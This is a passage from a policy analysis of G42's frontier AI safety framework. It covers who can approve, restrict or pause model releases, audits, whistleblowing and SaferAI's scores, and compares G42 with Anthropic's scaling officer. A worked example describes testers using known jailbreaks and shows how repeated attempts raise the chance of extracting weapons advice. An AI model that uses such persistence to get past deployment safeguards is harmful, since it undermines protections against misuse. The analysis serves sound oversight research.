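This kind of leaderboard suits the presumption well because, if it tests G42's models and outside ones on the same questions, anyone can see which scored lower. However, a ranking does not show whether any of the models is definitively below a threshold, so that has to be judged separately. The leaderboard also covers chemistry, for which G42 has no threshold, so a worrying chemistry score would not trigger anything in the framework.

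It is unclear whether G42 still maintains the X-Risks leaderboard. In the October 2025 report, a case study on G42's contribution to AI evaluation describes two other leaderboards in detail but omits X-Risks. MEDIC, from the group's health company M42, rates medical language models on criteria such as clinical reasoning and ethics. AraGen rates the quality of answers in Arabic. Neither measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The report also mentions new benchmarks covering misinformation and "security-related prompts", but describes that work as still developing.

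G42's main safety documents contain no finding on whether any named model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, G42's *Publications* page listed four documents: the framework, the transparency report and two papers about employment. The transparency report's chapters on governance and testing give no benchmark score, comparator or threshold finding for Jais or any other language model.

The framework's coverage may explain part of this. G42 promises to evaluate "our models", which, read plainly, includes Jais, and the framework's reference to Arabic suggests that G42 had such models in mind. But G42 may not count Jais as a frontier model or among its most capable. It could therefore have run a quick benchmark check on Jais, applied the presumption and had no reason to involve anyone else.

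K2 Think, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, is a more important test. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released it in September 2025, seven months after the framework. Ibrahim (2025), in *K2 Think launch reflects UAE's commitment to responsible AI development*, called it the world's most advanced open-source model of that type. The claim calls for some caution because it comes from launch-day coverage in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, but a company that welcomes such a description can hardly class the model as ordinary. Since the university was a joint developer, it is unclear whether G42 counted K2 Think among "our models" or left the testing to its partner.

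Model cards, the technical summaries that developers issue with their models, may contain results. This seems unlikely for the earlier cards, because G42 wrote in October 2025 that it was still adding responsible-AI information to cards that had until then been technical. G42 may also have tested these models and kept the results private, since the framework's passage on testing does not require it to publish them. METR's template calls for developers to publish their benchmark scores with every model release. Outsiders cannot distinguish a G42 model that passed by presumption from one that nobody tested.

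G42 could remove that doubt by publishing, for each model, the benchmark, the two scores, the comparator's name and the source of the finding that the comparator was definitively below the threshold. This would take a few lines per model and would not help an attacker. G42 intends to update its transparency report every year, so it could start with the next edition, due around October 2026.

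## Who can approve, restrict or stop a release

If a G42 model crosses a capability threshold, G42 must give it stronger protection. Under the framework's rule, as reproduced by METR, if G42 cannot reach the necessary Deployment Mitigation Level, "the model's deployment must be restricted". If it cannot reach the necessary Security Mitigation Level, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". This rule does not specify who orders the restriction or pause.

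G42's announcement was no more specific about who decides. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad reported that "G42" would add safeguards, change a system's behaviour or limit deployment if a model approached a threshold. Other developers also make such promises in the name of the whole company. Microsoft writes "we will pause" and Amazon "we will not deploy". But Microsoft gives the final decision to its executive officers for AI governance, and Amazon's senior leadership approves the safeguards for a model over a threshold and reviews their test results as part of a go/no-go decision. At Meta, a leadership team can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. The only comparable body in G42's framework is the Frontier AI Governance Board, whose listed duties don't include approving or refusing anything.

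G42 could "restrict" a model by selling it only to vetted customers, removing a feature, holding it back from some countries or not releasing it at all. The rule does not require the restriction to achieve a particular result, so G42 could comply by closing the service to one group of customers while everyone else could still extract weapons advice. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model until it has put adequate extra safeguards in place, and Meta's instruction for a model at its high-risk threshold is "Do not release". G42 made a stricter promise at Seoul, agreeing not to deploy a model at all if no safeguards could bring its risk below the threshold. If both the rule and the Seoul promise apply, a restriction is adequate only when it keeps the residual risk below the threshold. That seems the right reading, but someone at G42 needs the authority to insist on it when a launch date is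 close.

The phrase "cannot be achieved" is also unclear. If the safeguards team needs six more weeks and the launch is in two, G42 can reach the level, but not in time. A cautious reader would say that G42 must delay or restrict the launch. A business unit could answer that the rule does not apply, because the level is achievable and the team is working on it.

The pause applies only to work that would make the model in question more capable. The existing weights remain as easy to steal as before, and G42 could start training a new model of similar ability under the same weak security. Anthropic's policy, as METR extracted it in 2025, addressed both problems. If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, and it would not train comparable models until its security met the required standard.

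A model that misses its security level can also stay on sale. G42 writes that the deployment levels presume "that our development environment's information security has not been violated", so they no longer protect anyone once the weights are stolen. A security failure therefore weakens the case for deployment as well as for further training, but the rule stops only the training. A sensible executive would probably restrict sales too, though the framework does not require this or specify which executive should do it.

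*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42 75% for having defined protocols for go/no-go decisions and 90% for having a risk committee at management level, but 0% for risk owners, meaning people answerable for a particular risk. It supports the 75% by quoting G42's benchmark presumption and its promise of in-depth tests. Those passages describe a procedure that ends with a finding about a model's abilities, before anyone decides about release, and neither names who makes that decision, so the 0% is a better guide to who can stop a launch.

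### Internal use and open weights

The restriction rule does not seem to cover a model that G42 uses only internally, because the deployment levels are for "products deployed externally". The security levels still apply, but they mainly protect against theft rather than misuse by employees with legitimate access, such as asking the model to plan a cyberattack.

"Externally" is also hard to apply to a group of companies. If Inception supplied a model to M42, G42's health company, staff could regard that as an internal transfer even if M42's doctors used the model with patients. Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached one of its thresholds for AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a frontier model "extensively internally". One concern about internal use is that a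 model could speed up AI research inside the company that built it. G42 has no threshold for that ability, which may be why it left internal use out.

G42's other rules fill some of this gap. Its October 2025 report describes a policy that defines what staff may use generative AI for, but it covers everyday topics such as privacy, confidentiality and checking outputs. The RAI Review Committee, also described in the report, assesses AI systems before deployment whether or not customers will use them, so it could stop a dangerous internal tool.

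G42's framework implies, but does not state, a ban on publishing the weights of models that need SML 2 or higher. SML 2 requires G42 to make it highly unlikely that a malicious person could obtain the weights, which is impossible once anyone can download them, and G42's website mentions potential open-source release only at SML 1. However, the stated consequence of missing a security level is a pause in further development. Read literally, this means G42 could publish the weights of a model that needed SML 2 and then only have to stop improving it. G42 is unlikely to defend that reading, and could rule it out by stating that it will not publish the weights of any model that needs SML 2 or higher.

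Contracts could not replace a rule on releasing model weights. G42 has started to use "flow-down requirements", which are conditions it passes on to outside partners about what they may do with a model. These can bind a partner that signs a contract, but would be very hard to enforce against anonymous users who downloaded a copy. Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to release weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. That is a looser standard than a ban, but it still requires the company to make that judgement before publishing.

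### The four bodies of October 2025

The October 2025 report gives much more detail about who approves what. It divides the work among four bodies but names none of their members.

The frontier committee has the clearest authority over frontier AI. G42 tasks it with "evaluating and approving" sensitive, frontier and high-risk uses of AI before deployment. This gives the committee the power to decide, which the February 2025 framework never gave the Frontier AI Governance Board. The committee also carries out risk assessments, verifies compliance and prepares responses to incidents.

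However, the committee approves "use cases", and a general-purpose model can have thousands of them. The committee could approve a customer-service assistant built on a new model without considering whether the model itself should be available to the public. The categories are also loosely defined. G42 says it classifies AI systems in line with the European Union's AI Act, in which "high-risk" refers to areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and health. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might not be high-risk in that sense. It would then reach the committee only if someone classed it as frontier, a term G42 does not define in its account of the committee.

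The RAI Review Committee evaluates and approves AI products and systems more generally. It can recommend changes, request additional safeguards and, "in extreme cases", stop a project because the risk is unacceptable or the project falls short ethically. This power to stop a project is the strongest that G42 gives to any of these bodies. G42 calls the committee an independent body that serves all the group's companies and has no conflicts of interest with any team. That would make it more independent than the board, which Inception's chief executive led in February 2025, but outsiders cannot check the claim without the members' names.

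G42 does not define the extreme cases in which a project can be halted. Its description of this power does not mention the framework's thresholds, so it is uncertain whether crossing one would be enough to justify a halt. It is also unclear whether a finished product already on sale still counts as a "project". For systems already in use, G42 uses milder language, saying that the committee investigates, analyses and "recommends corrective actions".

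The RAI Team's specialists run the programme day to day. According to G42, the team is responsible for "signing off on projects and greenlighting these as AI initiatives". The team also advises product teams, helps them reduce risks and troubleshoots ethical problems, so it may have to judge a project it has spent months helping to fix. It will know the project better than an outsider would, but it may be slow to admit that its own advice did not work.

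The RAI Executive Council sits above these three. It oversees the RAI Team's work and makes strategic decisions about the programme, but G42 gives it no part in individual releases. Its authority comes from the group chief executive, so he could presumably overrule it, and perhaps the bodies below it. G42 does not say whether he can overrule a refusal to release a model.

Some of these powers may not yet have been in use in October 2025. G42's RAI policy consists of principles and 23 initiatives that put them into practice. The initiatives include the frontier framework and the three governing bodies other than the RAI Team. G42 wrote that many initiatives were under way and that it would activate the rest "in the near term", but it gave a status only for the council, which it said was ready to start work.

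### Who signs last

The October report gives two answers on who grants final approval. Its description of the RAI Team assigns sign-off to that team. The frontier committee and the RAI Review Committee inform the team of their assessments, which makes them sound like advisers. In the workflow chart, the two committees carry out a joint review, followed by the words "Sign-off required before go-live". The chart doesn't specify who signs, but the position of the words suggests that the committees do.

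These passages can be reconciled in at least three ways. The team may greenlight a project at the start, as an "AI initiative" that belongs in the programme, and leave the launch to the committees, which fits the wording best. The committees may decide on the launch, and the team may then check that the paperwork is complete. Or the team may decide after hearing from the committees.

The difference matters if the frontier committee refuses to approve a model but the RAI Team believes that a new filter has solved the problem. The launch stops in the first two cases, but the team can go ahead in the third. G42 provides no rule for such a dispute. The council would be the natural body to settle it, because it oversees both the process and the team, but G42 does not give it that task.

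It is also unclear how many committees must agree. Before development, the RAI Review Committee reviews every risk assessment and passes those for frontier models to the frontier committee. If either committee finds the risk too high, the developers must work with the RAI Team to reduce it, and if they can't, "the project does not proceed". Each committee therefore has something close to a veto at that stage. For the launch stage, G42 mentions only "the relevant review committee", in the singular, which must ensure that the risks are adequately mitigated. So a frontier model might need two approvals to begin development and one to launch, although the workflow chart shows both committees reviewing it at the end.

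G42's rules are clearest for systems it buys. The committees review and sign off the assessments of outside products, and the company does not buy a product if they find the risk too high or lack the information to judge it. G42 has no equally clear rule for its own models, though it could learn far more about them.

### Did the frontier committee replace the board?

G42 does not mention the Frontier AI Governance Board in the October report, so it does not say there whether the frontier committee replaced the board. The report contains three names that probably refer to this committee, since they appear at the same points in the process. They are the "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee" in the chapter on governing bodies, the "RAI Frontier Model & Sensitive Use Case Committee" in several other places, and the "Frontier Governance Committee" in the workflow chart.

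The best evidence that the committee replaced the board is a list of the framework's main elements, which G42 has published twice. The February 2025 version, issued as a press release, includes the board, which "oversees model compliance, safety protocols, and incident response". The October version lists the committee instead, with the same three tasks in the same words. The rest of the list is also similar, with entries on thresholds and audits. Whoever updated the list evidently thought the committee now did the board's job.

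Other evidence suggests that the board has not been replaced. In February 2026, G42's web page about the framework still described a "dedicated Frontier AI Governance Board" that oversaw safety protocols, compliance and incident response. The page might have been out of date. But replacing the board would require a change to the framework, which only the Executive Leadership Committee can approve, and G42 has not announced a revision on its pages about the framework. The October report does not mention the Executive Leadership Committee either.

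Later documents do not settle the matter. G42's February 2026 announcement of its agreement with Credo AI cited the framework and the transparency report as proof of the company's leadership in responsible AI, but named no governing body (G42, 2026). It also mentioned a Responsible AI Compendium, which was not among the four documents on G42's publications page that month. In May 2026, G42's download page for the framework named neither the board nor the committee.

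Replacement seems the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. Both bodies could also exist, with the committee approving uses and the board checking afterwards that staff followed the framework. That would be a sound arrangement, because different people would make and review each decision. Or G42 may have given the same four executives a new title and broader responsibilities.

If the committee did replace the board, some of the board's duties may have disappeared. The committee's published duties do not include investigating reports of non-compliance or sending serious cases to the Executive Leadership Committee. The RAI Review Committee now investigates incidents, but it has no stated duty to report them to top management. Nobody would be responsible for proposing changes to the framework either, including the higher threshold that G42 has promised to add.

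The committee's powers would be more secure if G42 wrote them into the framework. The framework currently contains the thresholds and the duty to restrict or pause, but the power to approve is in the October report. G42 can change the arrangements described in that report in its next annual edition, without the formal approval that a change to the framework needs.

### Exceptions to the rules

A business leader who expects that a project won't comply with G42's RAI policy, or discovers that it doesn't, must "seek explicit advance approval for any deviation". G42 handles the request under its Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Framework, the company's general system for managing business risks. If it grants a temporary exception, it must assign someone to bring the project back into compliance by the time the exception expires.

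Staff will sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule, and an exception procedure lets them ask beforehand instead of quietly ignoring it. A written request also creates a record that an auditor can check. An expiry date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent by neglect, although G42's reference to "cases where temporary exceptions are granted" suggests that it may also grant permanent ones.

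G42 does not identify who approves the request. The approver might be a risk committee, a chief risk officer or the group's top management, depending on the ERM Framework. Neither the RAI Team nor the two committees has a stated role in the approval, so the people who know most about a model's dangers may not be asked. The business leader who makes the request is also likely to want the launch.

It is unclear whether an exception to the RAI policy could override the Frontier AI Safety Framework. One part of the October report lists the policy and the framework as two of six separate documents, which suggests that the policy's exception procedure does not apply to the framework. But the policy's 23 initiatives also include the framework, the frontier committee and red-teaming. On that basis, skipping the committee's review would deviate from the policy, and a business leader could apply for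 permission to do it.

If exceptions extend that far, they weaken the rule on restricting deployment. The Executive Leadership Committee must approve any permanent change to the framework, but someone below it might be able to suspend the same rule for one product. G42 could prevent this by excluding the duties to restrict and pause from the exception process. It could also give the frontier committee a veto over any exception involving a frontier model.

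### One model from first assessment to launch

Suppose an Inception team wants to build an Arabic and English reasoning model, sell it through a cloud service and later publish its weights. The table shows which rules in the February 2025 framework and the October 2025 report would apply at each stage.

| Step | Who decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First risk assessment | The RAI Review Committee reviews it | An RAI Ambassador, chosen by the business unit's own leaders, may write it |
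| Classing the model as frontier | Not specified | If staff class it as ordinary, the frontier committee may never see it |
| Permission to start | Either committee can stop it; the RAI Team probably gives the green light | No rule if the team and a committee disagree |
| Threshold determination | Not specified | "Independent teams" test the model, but nobody has the task of drawing the conclusion |
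| Choosing the necessary DML and SML | Not specified | The framework is unclear about which level goes with which threshold |
| Judging whether the safeguards are good enough | Probably the "relevant review committee" | No measurable standard |
| Restricting deployment | Not specified; the frontier committee can refuse approval | An exception might override the refusal |
| Pausing further training | Not specified; the RAI Review Committee might use its power to halt | That power is for "extreme cases" |
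| Go-live | The committees, the RAI Team or both | Two passages conflict |
| Withdrawal after launch | Not specified | The RAI Review Committee can recommend action, but may not be able to order it |

The first assessment takes place before there is a model to test. It can describe the intended customers and the planned training data, but whether the finished model will have dangerous biological capabilities can only be guessed at. The committees therefore know least about a project when their power to stop it is clearest.

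Suppose next that the in-depth tests convince everyone that the model has crossed the biology threshold, and staff decide it needs DML 2. Testers then try 200 times to get weapons advice out of the protected model, using a range of known jailbreaks, and succeed six times (3%). DML 2 requires that even a determined person should not be able to obtain such advice "reliably".

A rate of 3% could support either conclusion. The advice is not reliably available to someone who asks once, but a determined person will keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With 50 attempts it is about 78%. At G42, the outcome depends on whoever interprets "reliably". xAI avoids some of this uncertainty by requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on its own biology and chemistry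 benchmark. A 3% rate would meet that standard, but a fixed threshold can be falsely reassuring if attackers are more persistent than the benchmark assumes.

The frontier committee seems the right body to order a restriction, since it verifies compliance with safety protocols. Suppose it finds DML 2 unmet and refuses to approve general sale. The developers propose selling the model to 40 vetted hospitals and universities instead, and the committee agrees. The rule has worked in this case, because the committee has restricted the deployment without needing an explicit power to order it.

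The head of the business, who has already promised the model to a larger group of customers, could then apply for a three-month exception. If the ERM process allows the exception, the model would go on general sale with the same 3% failure rate. The RAI Team might treat the exception as sufficient and sign off. G42's description of the process does not require anyone to tell the frontier committee.

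A security problem would be harder for the committee to deal with. Suppose staff discover that hundreds of employees can copy the weights, so the model does not meet SML 2 either, and another round of training is due to start on Monday. Under the framework, G42 must not start it, but the frontier committee's power is over uses of AI, and refusing a use would not stop the training. The RAI Review Committee could halt the project if it regarded the case as extreme. Otherwise, the pause depends on the head of the training team knowing the rule and applying it, perhaps against the wishes of whoever set the deadline.

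After launch, a decision to restrict or stop a model may have to come within hours, for example if an approved user posts a jailbreak online that works every time. Under G42's workflow, deployment teams track the model's performance and report breaches to the business owners, the "second line" (risk and compliance staff outside the business unit) and the independent committees. The business owners probably control the service and could switch it off fastest, but they would also lose the revenue. The frontier committee must "develop and implement" incident response plans, whereas the board only had to develop one. Implementing a plan could include suspending a model if the plan provides for it, but G42 has not published any such plan.

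Finally, the developers ask to publish the weights, as they had planned from the start. The committee's earlier approval was for a cloud service with 40 known customers, so it should not cover this release, but G42 has no explicit rule that a change from hosted access to open weights needs a new approval. OpenAI, by contrast, lists releasing weights among the changes that can bring an existing model back under its framework. If the developers asked the frontier committee, it could refuse, and it should, because the model needs SML 2 and anyone who downloaded the weights could run it without its filters.

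## Audits, reporting channels and outside assessments

The frontier committee's refusal of a model would protect people only if staff obeyed it or someone noticed that they hadn't. G42 has promised several checks that could reveal such a breach. In its February 2025 press release, G42 said it would carry out internal governance audits, commission an outside review every year and publish a transparency report. On its website, it promised to publish the transparency report annually and to investigate breaches. In its framework, it also promised that staff can report breaches anonymously and that top management will receive regular reports of test results.

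| Check | What G42 promised | What was public by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audits | Independent audits of compliance with its policy | Nothing |
| External audits | One every year, to verify compliance with the framework | No auditor, date, scope or finding |
| Transparency report | One every year, with safety insights and risk assessments | One edition, from October 2025, with no model's risk assessment |
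| Investigation of non-compliance | The board investigates, and staff can report anonymously | A hotline, but no count of reports or investigations |
| Internal reports on test results | At least every six months, to the board and the Executive Leadership Committee | Nothing, though G42 did not promise to make these public |

A web search in early October 2026 found no second transparency report and no external review. This is weak evidence that neither exists, because G42 could have published either without much notice. The second report is also not late yet, since the first came out in October 2025.

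### Audits

External audits could be the strongest of these checks, because people who work for G42 run all the others. The first annual audit was due by February 2026 if the cycle began when G42 published the framework, or by August 2026 if it began after the six-month set-up phase. G42 should therefore have completed at least one audit, but its publications page listed none in February 2026.

G42 may still have kept its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the nonprofit SaferAI, quotes the audit commitment, which commits G42 to holding audits but not to publishing the results. G42 could remove the doubt by naming the auditor and stating when the audit took place, what it covered and whether it found a breach.

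In October 2025, G42 still described the external audits in the future tense and promised details on later pages, but those pages add little. The workflow chart has a box on auditing, under which staff document risks and responsibilities and carry out conformity assessments "as needed". In another passage, G42 says it is working to incorporate external audits. It does not explain who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can see or who receives the findings.

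The internal audits may have lapsed. G42 included them in its February 2025 list of the framework's main elements, but the October version of the list mentions only external audits. G42's 23 responsible-AI initiatives also include external audits but not internal ones. G42 has not explained the omission or announced a change to the framework, so its commitment to internal audits formally stands. SaferAI found that xAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened some commitments between versions of their frameworks without clear justification. It argues that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is learning or backsliding unless it publishes a log of changes and the reasons for them.

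A compliance audit can only compare what staff did with what the rules required. For K2 Think, the reasoning model that G42 released with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, an auditor could ask for the benchmark scores and the name of the outside model used for comparison. The auditor could not find that the wrong person had made the threshold determination, because the framework doesn't assign that decision to anyone. The audit might also not cover the requirement for the frontier committee's approval, because it appears in the transparency report and not in the framework. An auditor with a wider brief could report these gaps.

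SaferAI and METR know the framework well, but both helped to write it, so as auditors they would be checking their own advice. G42 might also consider the Responsible AI Future Foundation, a research institute it set up in Abu Dhabi with Microsoft and the university. G42 describes the foundation as independent of its founders, but Microsoft is a G42 shareholder and the university is G42's partner on K2 Think, so a firm with no such ties would be more credible. That firm would need access to test records and committee minutes, and staff who could judge a biological risk evaluation.

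G42 also plans to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Independent bodies can certify that a company meets the standard, but G42 has promised only alignment. The standard covers a company's general management processes, so certification would not show that G42 had judged a particular model correctly.

If G42 skipped an audit, the only consequence might be damage to its reputation. Its Seoul commitments are voluntary, and it may well fall outside California's Senate Bill 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation under that law.

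### Test results and the transparency report

The internal reports on test results matter because the framework's passages on testing and on the board's duties don't require anyone to report a dangerous result upwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a separate commitment to produce detailed internal reports on capability evaluations at least every six months and share the results with both bodies. If staff follow it, the committee will learn what G42's models can do even when no one has breached the framework.

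With a report only every six months, a model could be on sale for months before the board and the committee learn that it has crossed a threshold. For example, if staff report every January and July, and tests in February show that a model has crossed the biology threshold, the two bodies might not read the result until July. Amazon avoids this delay by requiring a report whenever a model exceeds a threshold. G42's reports also don't require the two bodies to decide anything. If the six months ran from the framework's publication, staff should have completed three reports by August 2026, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

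G42 has published one transparency report, as promised, but it falls short of the "key safety insights and risk assessments" the company announced. G42 describes how staff assess risks before they develop, deploy or buy an AI system, but gives no results from those assessments. It does report that 92% of full-time employees have completed basic training on AI risks, ethics and the EU's AI Act. Figures on the committees' work would have been more useful, such as how many models they reviewed, how many they refused and how many exceptions to the rules G42 granted.

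G42 had good reasons to leave out some of this information, since some of the governing bodies may not have started work when the report came out, and detailed test results could help an attacker. It could still publish simple counts next time. In the same report, G42 says its Seoul pledge includes clear public reporting on models' capabilities and limitations, which a description of procedures does not provide.

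G42 also mentions a detailed two-year roadmap for its responsible-AI work but does not publish the milestones. The second edition could list which of the 23 initiatives are complete, name the committees' members and give the date of the first external audit. If G42 again describes its audits as planned, that would suggest the checks are not yet working.

G42 has published nothing about investigations into non-compliance, so outsiders don't know whether the board has opened one or sent a material case to the Executive Leadership Committee. There may have been no breaches to investigate. If there have been any, G42 could publish the number of cases and their outcomes without identifying the people involved.

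### G42 Voice

Employees, partners and other stakeholders who suspect a breach can report it to G42 Voice, an anonymous ethics and compliance hotline managed by an outside company. G42 says that what it learns from the hotline helps improve its responsible-AI processes. In October 2025, G42 was still introducing structured procedures for reporting AI incidents.

Employees can instead talk to the RAI Ambassador in their business unit, who can contact the RAI Team directly. That may be quicker for an everyday question. But the employee would not be anonymous, and the unit's leaders choose the ambassador, which is a problem if the concern is about those leaders.

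Because an outside operator runs the hotline, a complaint about a member of the Frontier AI Governance Board does not have to start with that member or the member's staff. Hotline operators usually pass complaints to someone at the client company, but G42 doesn't identify that person in its transparency report. It refers readers to its Whistleblowing and Non-Retaliation Policy for the anonymous mechanisms and to the report's section on incidents for further details. That section describes the hotline but not who receives the complaints.

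Suppose an engineer calls the G42 Voice hotline because she believes the General Counsel pressed colleagues to close an investigation into an Inception model too early. Under the framework, the board investigates reports of non-compliance, and the General Counsel has a seat on it. Many companies also send hotline reports to their legal or compliance department. If G42 does the same, the complaint could reach the General Counsel. G42 may have a rule against this in the policy, but it does not mention one in its public account of the hotline.

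Anthropic's policy dealt with a similar problem by requiring a way to pass reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to one or more of the company's directors. G42 could have the hotline operator send any complaint about a member of the board or the frontier committee straight to a director from outside management, such as the Microsoft executive among G42's directors.

The title of G42's policy implies protection against retaliation, but the transparency report gives no details. It is unclear whether the protection covers former employees, or the partners and stakeholders who can use the hotline. Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI commits to protecting staff who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Reporting to the government could be awkward for a G42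 employee in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives G42 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, the same as Anthropic. In the passages it cites, G42 promises reporting channels, anonymity and prompt handling of reports. The Anthropic passages also cover retaliation and complaints about the responsible officer, so the equal scores seem generous to G42.

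### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study is the fullest outside assessment of G42's framework, but it covers only the text. Its researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. They took the criteria from an earlier paper, co-written by several of them, that adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

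For each criterion, the researchers gave a mark between 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, and 100%, for an exemplary one. A mark of 25% means the company has partly addressed the criterion with limited information. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones such as "we will". One researcher made the initial assessment of governance, another assessed the other three dimensions, and two more checked the marks for consistency. The table gives the results, with a separate column for the criterion on having an executive risk officer.

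| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 0% |
| **G42** | **24%** | **17%** | **18%** | **24%** | **38%** | **25%** |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 0% |
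| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 25% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 0% |

Anthropic's marks are for the version of its policy from May 2025, which it rewrote in February 2026.

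SaferAI ranks G42 third overall and second on governance. It praises G42's clearly worded security levels, its pairing of thresholds with safeguards, its governance board and its plans for audits. It criticises G42 for imprecise thresholds and for not committing to share evaluation results. G42 also has no plans for assurance processes, ways of showing that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm.

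G42 scores lower on some of the criteria most relevant to who decides. It gets 25% for an executive risk officer because it mentions similar roles, such as the Chief Responsible AI Officer, but doesn't describe them in detail. It gets 0% for oversight by a committee of its directors, compared with 90% for OpenAI and Naver, and 0% for a central team that coordinates risk management.

SaferAI's score of 90% for G42's management risk committee looks too high. Under the criterion, the committee should meet regularly and, ideally, make the decisions on risk, but G42 has published neither a meeting schedule for the Frontier AI Governance Board nor a statement that it has this power. SaferAI also gives G42 50% for having people who can challenge management, because the board plausibly does so. It therefore credits the same board with both making decisions and challenging the people who make them,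 though G42's framework doesn't clearly give it either role.

G42's score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. External audits carry a tenth of the governance score, so G42's 90% there supplies nine of its 38 governance points. If SaferAI had given G42 zero on that criterion because no audit has appeared, its governance score would be about 29% and its overall score 22%, and it would still rank third. The executive risk officer criterion carries only a thirtieth of the governance score. If G42 raised its mark there from 25% to 100% by giving one named officer clear authority and adequate staff, its overall score would rise by about 0.6 points. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone at G42 can stop a launch.

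### What the scores measure

SaferAI's researchers assessed companies' written commitments but did not investigate whether the companies kept them. They write that this may score a company too low if its practices are better than its document, or too high if it doesn't follow through on a detailed one. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Rankings change when assessors also consider conduct. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts published research and model cards, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

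The scores do not measure how well a promised check would work. G42 and Anthropic share the top mark, 90%, for sharing information with other companies and governments. G42 earned part of its mark by promising to give more detailed information to the UAE government. The criterion rewards firm promises like this one, but the UAE government is closely tied to G42's chairman.

Companies outside the leading five got the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from them, or that companies with less capable models can write more ambitious policies because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's best marks include those for its committee and external audits. The second explanation may well apply to G42, since an annual audit is easy to promise when no model is thought to be near a threshold.

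SaferAI also has a disclosed conflict of interest, because its researchers helped devise the criteria and then marked a framework that SaferAI had helped write. Even if they were not lenient, G42 may have scored well partly because it took SaferAI's advice, which presumably covered the things SaferAI considers important. The study gives G42 several zeros and publishes the reasoning for every mark, so others can check its judgements. But G42's third place would be more convincing if assessors who had no part in drafting the framework had reached the same result.

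METR treats accountability as one of the common elements of the same twelve policies, but SaferAI gave them a median governance score of 20%. The results differ because METR compares what the policies contain, while SaferAI measures them against the standards of older high-risk industries. No company scored zero on governance, so all twelve have at least some relevant provisions. For example, Cohere delegates authority to its chief scientist, which is an accountability provision, but SaferAI gave this arrangement only 25% as a substitute for an executive risk officer.

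## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer compares

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, got the highest mark for an executive risk officer in SaferAI's study. Anthropic calls its officer the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), after its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of G42's framework. It published the policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The largest revision, in February 2026, kept the RSO but removed the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, so descriptions written in 2025 are out of date.

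Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its Chief Science Officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, then Chief Technology Officer. Kaplan still seems to hold both jobs. The policy does not name the officer, but in April 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capabilities.

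### The office before 2026

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, the RSO had seven listed duties. The RSO approved relevant decisions to train or deploy a model, reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy, and oversaw how staff carried out the policy, including whether they had enough resources. The RSO also proposed changes to the policy, decided how to interpret it, received reports of non-compliance, and promptly told the directors about any breach that posed a material risk.

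G42's board has similar duties to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in proposing changes and looking into breaches, but it has no duty to approve decisions or interpret the rules. Someone with the power to interpret them would be useful at G42, because it is unclear whether a model at a threshold needs level 2 or level 3 protection. If Anthropic's rules had the same ambiguity, staff would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive, and the company would aim to clear it up in the next version.

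Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, its equivalent of G42's deployment and security levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model. ASL-3 required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to stop most attackers, other than states targeting the company, from stealing the model weights.

After a full round of tests on a model, staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below the thresholds and recommending what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the RSO then made "the ultimate determination". If they were not convinced, Anthropic treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections met ASL-3. The same two people decided whether the protections did.

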